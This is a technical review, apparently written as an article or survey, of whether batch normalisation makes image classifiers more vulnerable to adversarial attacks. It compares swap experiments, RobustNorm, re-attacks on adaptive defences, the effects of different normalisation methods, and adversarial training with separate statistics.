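Layer normalisation, which has no running statistics, gained 6.3 points under PGD, little more than a quarter of the 22.8 gained by the swap. The comparison is rough because the networks have different weights, but it suggests that most of the swap's benefit came from something batch statistics do beyond avoiding errors in the running statistics.

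The paper says that the alternatives always beat batch normalisation under attack, but Fixup did worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which weighs the size of the change to the input against the chance of causing an error. Other explanations of the vulnerability do not involve the stored statistics. For example, *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021) explains it in terms of the features a network learns.

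### One altered image among clean ones

Batch statistics remove any shift that all the images in a batch share, as they did with the effect of fog in the earlier example. Awais and colleagues attacked every image in batches of 128, so any shift common to the attacked images was common to the whole batch.

Suppose instead that an attack adds $s$ to a channel's value for $k$ of the $m$ images in a batch. The batch mean rises by $ks/m$. After the layer subtracts the mean, the shift remaining in each attacked image is

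$$s\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right).$$

The shift disappears if the attacker alters the whole batch, but more than 99% of it remains if the attacker alters only one of 128 images.

The variance changes this only slightly. A batch with 32 copies each of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a mean and variance of 5. Adding 2 to every value leaves the outputs in training mode unchanged. Changing a single 8 to a 10 raises its output from 1.34 to 2.20, compared with 2.24 if the statistics had stayed at their clean values. Batch statistics therefore cancel about 4% of the change to a lone attacked value.

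Real attacks push different images in different directions, so batch statistics cannot cancel the whole shift even when the attacker alters every image in the batch. But the regular pattern across batches suggests that all the images shared part of the shift, and the swap would remove that part.

Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, measured how much batch statistics can help when a whole batch changes in the same way. They added strong random noise to ImageNet photographs and classified them with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Accuracy was 0.4% with running statistics. With batch statistics it was 11.5% for batches of 8, 41.4% for batches of 64 and 44.8% for batches of 512. Running statistics that no longer fit the inputs can therefore destroy accuracy, and batch statistics can restore much of it. However, the noise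 was equally strong in every image and was not designed to cause a particular error.

A public image classifier would rarely receive a batch in which every image is adversarial. If an attacker sends one image among 127 clean ones, the batch statistics come almost entirely from clean images, much as running statistics do. Even if the hypothesis were correct, swapping the statistics would have very little effect on that image. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) shows that an attacker who controls more of the batch can use malicious inputs to change the predictions for other people's images.

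Smaller batches would give the attacked image more weight in its own statistics, but they are impractical. When Awais and colleagues computed the statistics from small batches, the batch-normalised network's accuracy fell to near zero. In a separate small test, *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) also recomputed the statistics at inference. This defence was inadequate even against FGSM, so the paper did not test it against PGD.

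Researchers could test the hypothesis without this problem by gathering statistics from a separate set of adversarial images, storing them, and then attacking the network again. This would correct the statistics without letting the images in a batch affect one another.

### Which network the attack targeted

An attack follows the gradient of one particular network. Replacing the statistics changes the function the network computes, so old adversarial examples may fail simply because they were computed for the original network. A fair test uses new examples computed against the changed network, taking into account each image's effect on the batch statistics. Awais and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

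*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) introduces Dent, a defence that adapts the network to each batch it receives. Dent computes batch statistics, then adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of the normalisation layers to make the network's predictions more confident. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Dent's accuracy was 82.5% against adversarial examples computed for the original network, but 21.2% when the attack ran against the adapting network.

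Wang and colleagues also switched on each part of Dent separately, which gives a second swap experiment. They attacked the changed network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all four. The rows below differ only in the statistics, with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed. Two columns show results for attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. The other two are for attacks with a limit on the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

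| Statistics at inference | Normal training, 1.5/255 per pixel | Normal training, overall size 0.2 | Adversarial training, 8/255 per pixel | Adversarial training, overall size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 8.8 | 9.2 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Batch | 11.7 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 44.1 |

The swap gained 2 to 3 points for normally trained networks, far less than the 23.5 points Awais and colleagues found on the same dataset. It reduced the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 2 to 3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may already give accurate statistics for adversarial images, while estimates from a test batch are noisier.

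The two experiments used different networks, but the strength of the attack probably matters more. The limit of 0.02 in the first experiment is about 5/255, more than three times the 1.5/255 that Wang and colleagues allowed for normally trained networks. A larger limit should leave fewer images correctly classified. Yet the undefended network in the first experiment kept 23.1% accuracy, against 8.8% in the second, and an undefended VGG11 kept 63.6%. Awais and colleagues' version of PGD probably missed many adversarial examples, so it is hard to know how much of the swap's gain would survive a better attack.

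Nandy and colleagues also swapped the statistics under attack, using 2,000 ImageNet images, with more encouraging results. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, robust accuracy rose from 34.2% to 41.1%. For another network, trained and attacked with a limit on the overall size of the change, it rose from 35.4% to 37.0%.

Their attack accounted only approximately for the changing statistics. They added random noise to test images, computed ten sets of batch statistics from them, and searched for examples that fooled the ten resulting networks on average. They note that the noise barely changed the statistics and that using one network instead of ten made almost no difference. The attack never calculated how its own changes to the images would alter the statistics, so an attack that did might remove some or all of the gain.

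### RobustNorm

Awais and colleagues did not recommend batch statistics as a defence, since small batches made them useless. They proposed a new layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the batch's range instead of its standard deviation:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\left(\max_j x_j-\min_j x_j\right)^p}.$$

The range is the distance between the largest and smallest values in the channel. They chose it because it does not require estimating the distribution and because, they argued, it can remove outliers, which might include an attacker's noise. Dividing by the full range, with $p=1$, made the network harder to train at first. They settled on $p=0.2$, which trained fastest, although other values later proved more robust.

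At that power, the division shrinks values only mildly. For the batch 2, 4, 6 and 8, the range is 6 and $6^{0.2}$ is about 1.43, so the 8 becomes 2.10. If the 8 were 80 instead, RobustNorm would output 23.8, while batch normalisation in training mode could output no more than 1.73. RobustNorm with $p=0.2$ restrains outliers much less than batch normalisation does in training mode, so its results need some other explanation.

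On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy for ResNet20 rose from 22% to 70%. For an ImageNet network under PGD, it rose from 4.4% to 20.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 62.9% to 61.6%. The 38-layer ResNet went from 20.8% to 72.3% under PGD, but only from 12.7% to 29.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The two attacks limit changes to the input differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, the large gap may mean that the network is blocking PGD's search for adversarial examples without having fewer of them.

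RobustNorm also depends on the batch. It takes both the mean and the range from the images being processed, and a single extreme value can set the range for all of them. Awais and colleagues tried a version that uses the running mean, which worked better with small batches and scored 18.7% under PGD on ImageNet. That version still takes the range from the current batch, so images processed together can affect one another's outputs.

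### Re-attacks on defences that adapt

Many other defences change something at inference, which raises the same problem of choosing what to attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them again in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Some of the nine clean up the image before classifying it and others adjust the network, but none swaps batch normalisation statistics. Croce and colleagues list Dent and the method of Nandy and colleagues among the defences they did not test. Their results therefore cannot directly refute the swap experiments, but they show how easily such experiments overstate robustness.

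All nine defences did worse than their designers had reported. Five used a network that adversarial training had already made robust. Four of those five made the network weaker, and the fifth did not improve it. The defences also took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four of the nine.

| What the defence does at inference | Reported | After re-attack | Same network without the defence |
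|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the image to suit a comparison with other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Makes the network more confident in its first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Alters the image until two edited copies get similar outputs | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Several of the inflated scores came from attacking the original network and reusing the examples against the defence. AutoAttack inflated the scores further because it returns the original image by default whenever its attack fails. It fails often against a robust network, so many of the supposedly adversarial images sent to the defence were clean. For one defence, keeping the unsuccessful but altered images reduced the score from 60.9% to 52.2%.

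The defence in the first row of the table gives evidence on the whole-batch question. It compares each image with others from the same batch, all of which the attacker had altered. It seemed to add 4.5 points of robust accuracy against adversarial examples computed for the original network. Croce and colleagues suspected that control of the whole batch might give the attacker an unfair advantage, so they tried comparison images that the attacker could not see or change. With these images, the gain disappeared. The defence had looked better when the attacker altered the whole batch, as in the calculation for batch statistics.

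The evidence for Dent is mixed. Wang and colleagues placed one adversarial image among 15 clean ones and found that Dent still did better than adversarial training alone within ten adjustment steps. They suggest that the clean images already had confident predictions, so the attacked image determined most of the adjustment. However, this result concerns the updates to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the calculation above still applies to the statistics.

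Most of Dent's advantage disappeared in a later re-evaluation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested Dent on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. One scored 57.3% without Dent. With Dent, it scored 80.1% when AutoAttack ran directly against the adapting network, but only 58.4% against PGD examples computed for the original network. Under the strongest attack in each case, Dent's largest gain across the seven networks was 2.4 points, and one network became slightly worse.

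Chen and colleagues also developed an attack that lets the defence adapt, searches for examples that fool all the adapted versions seen so far, and repeats. Ordinary PGD did about as well against Dent. But they also found that an attacker who collects many test images and chooses which ones to put together in a batch could break Dent completely.

They report that the version of Dent they tested updated only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so they did not test the swap of statistics by itself. Their result reverses the earlier warning about reused examples. The score was far too high when the normally trained network was tested on examples computed for the original, and when the adversarially trained networks were attacked directly as they adapted. An evaluation therefore has to try both attacks and keep the lowest score. Even the small gain that Wang and colleagues measured from batch statistics, from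 8.8% to 11.7%, could be an overestimate. Neither Croce and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues re-attacked the networks in the original swap experiment.

In *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Lo and Patel (2024) also built a defence on cleaner statistics, which they took from a second network trained on a different dataset and then frozen. They reasoned that an attack would concentrate on the main network and leave the second network's statistics mostly intact. On CIFAR-10, under a white-box attack on both networks together, limited to 8/255 per pixel, robust accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 0% for an undefended network and 51.6% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 87.5%, about 4 points higher than with adversarial training.

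However, the attack took only five steps, and Xie and Yuille's results show that a short PGD attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. The second network also sets each layer's scale and shift, so the gain may not come from cleaner statistics alone.

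## Comparisons of networks with and without batch normalisation

Another experiment trains one network with batch normalisation and one without, then attacks both. The normalised network runs in inference mode, so the other images in a batch cannot affect the result. Swapping the statistics in a trained network leaves its weights unchanged, but these two networks learn different weights, so the stored statistics are only one of many things that could make one easier to fool than the other.

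### Removing batch normalisation

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared networks with and without batch normalisation on five datasets. They mostly used VGG networks, which were not designed to rely on batch normalisation. Removing it from a ResNet would also disturb a design built around it. They tested the networks against random noise and the basic iterative method, an attack closely related to PGD. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The strength of the noise and the attack varied between datasets, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

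| Dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | Noise, without | Noise, with | Attack, without | Attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (small fully connected network) | 98.0 | 97.9 | 93.0 | 76.6 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6 | 94.5 | 83.6 | 78.1 | 31.3 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 78.9 | 73 | 53.8 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (a newer test set) | 75.3 | 77.3 | 66 | 60 | 36 | 20.9 |
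| ImageNet (VGG16, correct label in top five) | 90.4 | 91.5 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 36.5 | 25.8 |

Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack by 10 to 44 percentage points, while clean accuracy hardly changed or rose slightly. Galloway and colleagues also report double-digit losses from noise, but this table shows one only for MNIST. On ImageNet, the network with batch normalisation was more accurate under noise than the one without it.

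The gap under attack nearly disappeared in WideResNet, a more modern, wider version of ResNet. Accuracy under attack was 14.5% with batch normalisation and 13.1% with Fixup initialisation. With another implementation of the same attack, run on 2,048 images, the batch-normalised network was 5.9 points less accurate than the Fixup network, so the direction of the effect depended on the attack software.

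One network's lower score might also mean only that the attack's gradients worked better on it. To check this, Galloway and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and tested them on others. A normalised VGG13 had 42.9% accuracy on examples from an unnormalised VGG11, while an unnormalised VGG13 had 58.2% on examples from a normalised VGG11. They concluded that unnormalised networks have more stable features.

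But the source of the examples also matters, because Benz and colleagues found that examples from unnormalised networks fool other networks more often in general. With VGG19 as the source, the average success rate over six networks was 64.5% without batch normalisation and 51.3% with it. Averaging each target's accuracy over both sources in Galloway and colleagues' figures gives a fairer comparison. VGG13 then scores 48.0% without batch normalisation and 44.0% with it, while VGG19 scores about 56% in both cases. The transfer test therefore gives only weak support for the large gaps in the table.

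### Weight decay and the size of the image

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had argued in 2018 that networks become more vulnerable as their inputs get larger. Take a linear classifier with a weight $w_i$ for each of $d$ pixels. An attacker who may change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can move the output by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

Before training, the weights are typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so this sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Doubling an image's width and height therefore doubles the attacker's effect.

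Galloway and colleagues noted that the networks in that earlier work used batch normalisation, which might have produced the link. They enlarged the MNIST images from 28 pixels across to 56 and 84, and trained small networks with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack.

| Image width | Neither | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Both |
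|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7 | 22.9 | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2 | 8.6 | 87.9 | 66.2 |
| 84 | 47.6 | 6.1 | 87.9 | 65.1 |

When weight decay replaced batch normalisation, the larger images were no easier to attack. This makes sense because enlarging an image adds no information. If each pixel becomes four identical ones, a classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight and react to an attack exactly as before.

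Galloway and colleagues present this as the effect of substituting weight decay for batch normalisation. But the last column is also nearly flat, so weight decay removes the link with image size even when batch normalisation stays. Batch normalisation separately causes a loss of about 22 points, the difference between the last two columns. The result still matters in practice because Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested weakening weight decay in networks that use their method.

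### Tilted boundaries and growing gradients

Awais and colleagues write that Galloway and colleagues blamed the tilting of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier changes its answer. Galloway and colleagues' 2019 paper does not make that argument, although one of its co-authors had helped develop the theory and the results on weight decay fit it. The theory assumes that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary that cuts straight across the sheet stays far from most images. A boundary tilted until it lies almost flat against the sheet can still put every training image on the correct side, but a tiny step off the sheet will cross it.

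Later work shows how batch normalisation might cause such a tilt. In *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear classifier trained with batch normalisation converges to a uniform margin, where all training examples get equally strong scores. Ordinary training tends towards the maximum margin, which keeps the nearest example as far from the boundary as possible. The difference arises because normalisation fixes the average squared score in a batch, so a higher score for one example means lower scores for others, and the loss is smallest when all the scores are equal.

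Suppose one class has examples at (1, 0.1) and (3, 0.1), and the other has examples at (−1, −0.1) and (−3, −0.1). The maximum-margin boundary relies mainly on the first coordinate and is about 1.0 away from the nearest example. A classifier can give both examples in a class the same score only if it ignores the first coordinate. Every example is then 0.1 from the boundary, so an attacker needs only about a tenth of the change to cross it. Training itself tilts the boundary this way, and perfectly accurate running statistics would not move it, so the mismatch between training and inference is not the cause.

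Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, use the uniform margin to explain an experiment with very long training. Their networks without batch normalisation kept getting more robust long after clean accuracy had levelled off, while those with it did not become more robust. But the scores without batch normalisation are suspiciously high. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached about 60% accuracy against changes of 8/255 per pixel, compared with the 47% they quote for adversarial training. After so much training the loss is almost zero, and its gradient may be too small to guide PGD, the only attack they used. The networks without batch normalisation may therefore appear more robust only because the attack failed on them.

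Galloway and colleagues explain their results by arguing that normalisation discards information and distorts the distances between inputs, and that these effects build up over many layers. They connect this to a mathematical analysis by Yang and colleagues, in which batch normalisation makes gradients grow rapidly with depth. Large gradients with respect to the input would let a small change to an image greatly change the output.

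The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that batch normalisation can make this constant grow exponentially with depth, even if the weights never enlarge their input. The proof relies on carefully chosen weights and inputs, and for random pairs of nearby inputs the ratio hardly grew. It also assumes that the network uses batch statistics and that the attacker can change the whole batch, so it doesn't cover a network in inference mode.

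In experiments closer to ordinary use, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with batch normalisation often tolerated weak noise well but lost accuracy more abruptly as the noise grew than matched networks without batch normalisation.

Another theoretical paper, *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025), concludes the opposite, that normalisation layers shrink the Lipschitz constant exponentially. In inference mode, a normalisation layer with fixed statistics can either magnify or dampen a change in its input. Over 20 layers, a factor of 1.2 per layer would enlarge the change 38 times, while a factor of 0.8 would reduce it to about 1% of its size. The weights between the layers also enlarge or shrink the change, so the overall effect in a trained network cannot be determined from theory alone.

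### Normalisation methods that have no mismatch

Layer normalisation works the same way in training and at inference, so its effect on robustness cannot come from a mismatch between the two. The same is true of group normalisation, which divides an image's channels into groups and normalises each group separately, and of instance normalisation, which normalises each channel separately.

Benz and colleagues trained networks with each normalisation method and with none. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, with the overall size of the change to the input limited to 0.25.

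| Dataset and network | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 63.9 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 51.3 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.0 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 26.7 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.4 | 16.8 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
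| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 19.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 13.7 |

Every normalisation method made every network less robust. The average over the seven rows is 42.7% without normalisation, 31.1% with batch normalisation, 33.1% with layer normalisation and 32.7% with group normalisation. Layer normalisation lowered the average by about four-fifths as much as batch normalisation did, although it has no mismatch between training and inference. If the two methods were otherwise equally harmful, the mismatch would account for about 2 of the nearly 12 points lost with batch normalisation.

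This is strong evidence that the mismatch is not the whole cause. It fits the control in Awais and colleagues' swap experiment, where layer normalisation recovered only a small part of what batch statistics did. The ranking of the methods is less certain. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), for example, reports better robustness with batch normalisation than with group or instance normalisation.

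*Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) gives separate evidence that normalisation layers affect robustness without a mismatch. Sharpness-aware training searches for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and it also makes networks somewhat more robust. According to the paper, applying it only to the normalisation layers gives a similar gain, including in a vision transformer, which normally uses layer normalisation.

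### Useful but fragile features

Benz and colleagues explain the losses by what the networks learn. They treat a feature as any number that a network computes from an image $x$. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, a feature $f$ is useful when $y\,f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if that remains true after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

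Benz and colleagues propose that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on fragile features. The outline of a cat's ears might be a robust feature. A faint texture in the fur might predict the label equally well, but it is fragile because an attacker can reverse it with a change that nobody would notice.

One experiment used a dataset in which only fragile features predicted the label. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation never did better than guessing, while one with it began to learn after about 25 passes through the data. In another dataset, the robust and fragile features indicated different classes. The normalised network at first classified about 80% of images by their robust features, but later stopped using most of those features and relied on the fragile ones. The unnormalised network relied on the robust features throughout.

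These experiments are more informative than another comparison of robust accuracy because they don't depend on how well an attack works against the trained network. They also show that batch normalisation changes which features the weights encode, and correcting the running statistics afterwards would not undo this.

Benz and colleagues also compared the direction of the loss gradient at an image with its direction at a slightly noisy copy. The two directions agreed less in networks with batch normalisation, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of more fragile features. The difference remained when they compared batch normalisation with Fixup, even though clean accuracy was almost the same.

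In networks trained only on adversarial examples, batch normalisation made no difference to robust accuracy. One proposed explanation is that such training discards fragile features anyway. The mismatch account also predicts less harm from batch normalisation after adversarial training, so this finding doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

### Other differences between the networks

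Batch normalisation allows higher learning rates, which might also affect robustness. In one of Galloway and colleagues' tests, the normalised 8-layer VGG started with a learning rate ten times higher and scored 42.1% under attack, against 56.3% for the unnormalised network. But in their basic CIFAR-10 comparison, both networks used the same rate and the gap was 17 points. A higher learning rate is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, although the shared rate may have suited one network better than the other.

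Training speed is harder to rule out as an explanation. Benz and colleagues found that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. Normalised networks learn faster, so an unnormalised network might look more robust partly because it has learned fewer fragile features by the time training stops.

Normalised networks usually have higher clean accuracy, which often comes with less robustness, but this trade-off can't explain every loss of robustness. On CIFAR-10, layer normalisation lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 92.2% to 90.4% and still reduced its robust accuracy by 22 points.

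*Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) removed differences in clean accuracy by attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all its networks had classified correctly. Attacks on VGG networks succeeded more often with batch normalisation, but only by 3.9 points for FGSM, 1.8 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.6 for PGD. Galloway and colleagues had found gaps of 9 to 11 points for the same VGG designs. Their top-five scoring may explain part of the difference. PGD may also have fooled nearly every network in the later test, which would leave little room for a gap.

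The gap depends heavily on the strength of the attack. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Benz and colleagues measured accuracy under attack of 28.0% without batch normalisation and 19.5% with it when they limited the overall size of the change to each image to 0.25. When they instead allowed changes of 1/255 per pixel, accuracy was 2.2% without batch normalisation and 0.5% with it. An attack that fools both networks almost every time cannot show much difference between them. Galloway and colleagues say their own tests were not a formal security evaluation.

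### What the mismatch could still explain

Batch normalisation and layer normalisation could cause similar losses of robustness for different reasons. Layer normalisation takes its mean and variance from the attacked image itself, so the attacker can manipulate them directly. Batch normalisation's running statistics are fixed at inference but may fit the attacked image badly. The comparisons with layer normalisation therefore rule out the mismatch as the only reason why normalisation makes networks vulnerable, but it could still be one of several.

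Some recent theory supports the idea that more accurate statistics would help. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary mean and variance with shrinkage estimates, which pull the noisy values for many channels towards a common value. It proves that these estimates are more accurate when attacks are modelled as random disturbances, although real attackers choose their changes deliberately. It also reports good results on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. However, the method also reduces the layer's Lipschitz constant, which could improve robustness even if the statistics were no more accurate.

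A result in the 2019 study is also hard to reconcile with the reply. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with batches of different sizes. Among normalised networks with up to about 25 layers, robustness fell as the batches grew. Larger batches usually mean a smaller mismatch, so robustness should have risen if the mismatch were the main cause of the vulnerability. They increased the learning rate along with the batch size, but they did so for the unnormalised networks too, and the robustness of those networks showed little or no relation to batch size.

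## Adversarial training with separate or fixed statistics

Most of the networks compared so far were trained only on ordinary images. Adversarial training creates further problems for batch normalisation. Each training step generates adversarial images against the current weights, so the images change as the network learns, and the running averages must track changes in both the data and the weights. The attack must also run the layer in either training or inference mode. If it uses training mode, the network learns to resist examples aimed at a function that it doesn't compute at inference.

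Many recipes also train on the original images, called clean images, whose statistics may differ from those of adversarial ones. Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4 on clean images, and a mean of 8 and a variance of 6 on adversarial images. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 6 and a variance of

$$\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}+\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{2}+\frac{(\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{adv}})^2}{4}=5+4=9.$$

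These numbers fit neither kind of image well, but they do not create a mismatch between training and inference, because accurate running statistics would also be 6 and 9. A mismatch would appear if clean and adversarial images came in separate batches, because each batch would have its own statistics while the layer stored one average for both. The same fault lowered RetinaNet's score by 5 points. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which extended adversarial training to ImageNet, recommended batch normalisation and found it important to include both kinds of image in every batch.

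### Removing the clean images

Xie and Yuille found that this mixture left networks weak against attacks with many steps. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, on ImageNet with adversarial changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The attacks were targeted, so each tried to make the network choose a randomly picked wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. The attacks took 30 steps in training and 2,000 in the final test.

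In the final test, the network trained on both clean and adversarial images reached 20.9% robust accuracy, and the one trained only on adversarial images reached 39.2%. The ranking was reversed against a shorter attack, 10-step PGD, where the mixed network scored 56.2% and the other 52.5%. Removing only some of the clean images did not always help. Robust accuracy fell to 15.3% with 60% of them left, and rose above 20.9% only when 40% or fewer remained.

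Xie and Yuille suggested that the result arises because clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, and a network has trouble learning from statistics that mix them. They tested this in two ways while keeping all the clean images. One network had a separate set of batch normalisation layers for each kind of image and shared all its other weights. Another used group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image. They also tried logit pairing, a penalty that pushes the network towards similar outputs for a clean image and its adversarial copy.

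The table gives accuracy as a percentage. For networks with separate layers, the results use the adversarial set. The last column is for networks that used running statistics in the final part of training.

| Training images and normalisation | Clean images | 10-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD, running statistics late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, shared layers | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 | – |
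| Both kinds, shared layers, logit pairing | 73.5 | 48.8 | 23.0 | – |
| Adversarial only | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Both kinds, separate layers | 64.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| Both kinds, separate layers, logit pairing | 65.9 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 38.1 |
| Both kinds, group normalisation | 67.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 | – |

Networks with separate batch normalisation layers or group normalisation came within a point of the robust accuracy of the network trained only on adversarial images, so the clean images were not themselves harmful. All the robust networks lost some clean accuracy, though the one with group normalisation lost the least.

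Only the last column of the table directly tests the mismatch between training and inference. The 18.3 points gained by removing clean images do not measure it, because the mixed network normalised with mixed statistics in both modes. That network did worse because of what it learned from those statistics.

### Running statistics in the last ten passes

For the network trained only on adversarial images, Xie and Yuille compared the running statistics of 20 channels with the statistics of two random batches. The means were almost equal, but in some channels the batch variance had not converged to the running variance. They therefore used the stored running statistics for the last 10 of the 110 training epochs, so that the layers computed the same function in training as in inference. This avoids the runaway bias that Ioffe and Szegedy described, because a fixed mean does not rise to cancel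 the bias.

Robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the network trained only on adversarial images, by 1.6 for the one with separate layers, and by 2.8 for the one with separate layers and logit pairing. Xie and Yuille repeated the comparison with weaker training attacks, and across all 12 settings robust accuracy rose by between 1.3 and 3.3 points. The change required no extra training.

The running statistics account for a small part of the total improvement. They contributed 3.0 points (14%) of the 21.3-point gain from the mixed network's 20.9% to 42.2%. Their share is 8% with separate layers and 19% with separate layers and logit pairing.

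Even these shares may be too high, because using fixed statistics also removes the noise from batch statistics and changes the gradients, which leads to different weights. Recalibration would give a cleaner test. The gain is also close in size to the effect of other training choices, such as changing the batch size between 512 and 8,192, which moved robust accuracy by up to 1.4 points. Still, an improvement in all 12 settings is unlikely to be chance.

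Xie and Yuille also took a network trained on clean images and retrained only its normalisation layers on adversarial images. Its accuracy under 2,000-step PGD was 0%, so new statistics, scales and shifts could not make up for filters trained only on clean images. Retraining the normalisation layers of the adversarially trained network on clean images worked much better, raising its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%.

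The result may hold less strictly on easier data. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) found that retraining only the batch normalisation layers on adversarial images gave a CIFAR-10 network moderate robustness, even though its features were fragile, but that doing the same with random filters did not.

### Which mode the training attack should use

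Mądry and colleagues generated adversarial examples during training with batch normalisation in training mode, while TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, used inference mode. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the two modes on CIFAR-10 in six network designs, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

Inference mode raised clean accuracy in all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack changed little, by −0.3 to +0.2 points. With TRADES the differences were a little larger, from −0.6 to +1.1 points, but also had no consistent direction. By comparison, increasing weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in one network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points.

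Pang and colleagues recommend running the attack in inference mode because running it in training mode contaminates the running statistics. In training mode, the layer updates its averages at each step of the attack, so a ten-step attack causes ten updates from unfinished adversarial images before the one from the finished images. At PyTorch's default setting, the unfinished images would make up about 85% of the running average.

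Such averages mix statistics from weaker and stronger adversarial images, which may explain the lower clean accuracy. But if they were an important source of vulnerability, inference mode should have improved robust accuracy too. These experiments make a large effect on CIFAR-10 unlikely, but they do not rule one out on ImageNet, where Xie and Yuille found their gain.

### Separate statistics or separate scales and shifts

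A second set of batch normalisation layers adds a second set of statistics and another learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ for every channel. Xie and Yuille changed all of these together. Wu and Johnson treat them as independent choices, so a designer can separate the batch statistics in training, the running statistics at inference, or the scale and shift.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separated only the scale and shift. They trained ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images and on adversarial ones made by untargeted attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. When both kinds of image shared the same batch normalisation layers, robust accuracy was almost zero by the end of training. Giving each kind its own layers raised it above 34%, and sharing the statistics while separating the scale and shift worked equally well.

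Networks with layer or group normalisation also ended up with almost no robustness when clean and adversarial images shared a scale and shift. Mixed batch statistics cannot have caused these failures, because neither method uses batch statistics. Separate scales and shifts fixed these networks too.

This contradicts the 39.0% that Xie and Yuille reported for group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker, targeted attacks in the earlier experiments. The robust accuracies in the ImageNet table all come from targeted attacks, so they may be much higher than the networks' accuracy against an attacker who accepts any mistake.

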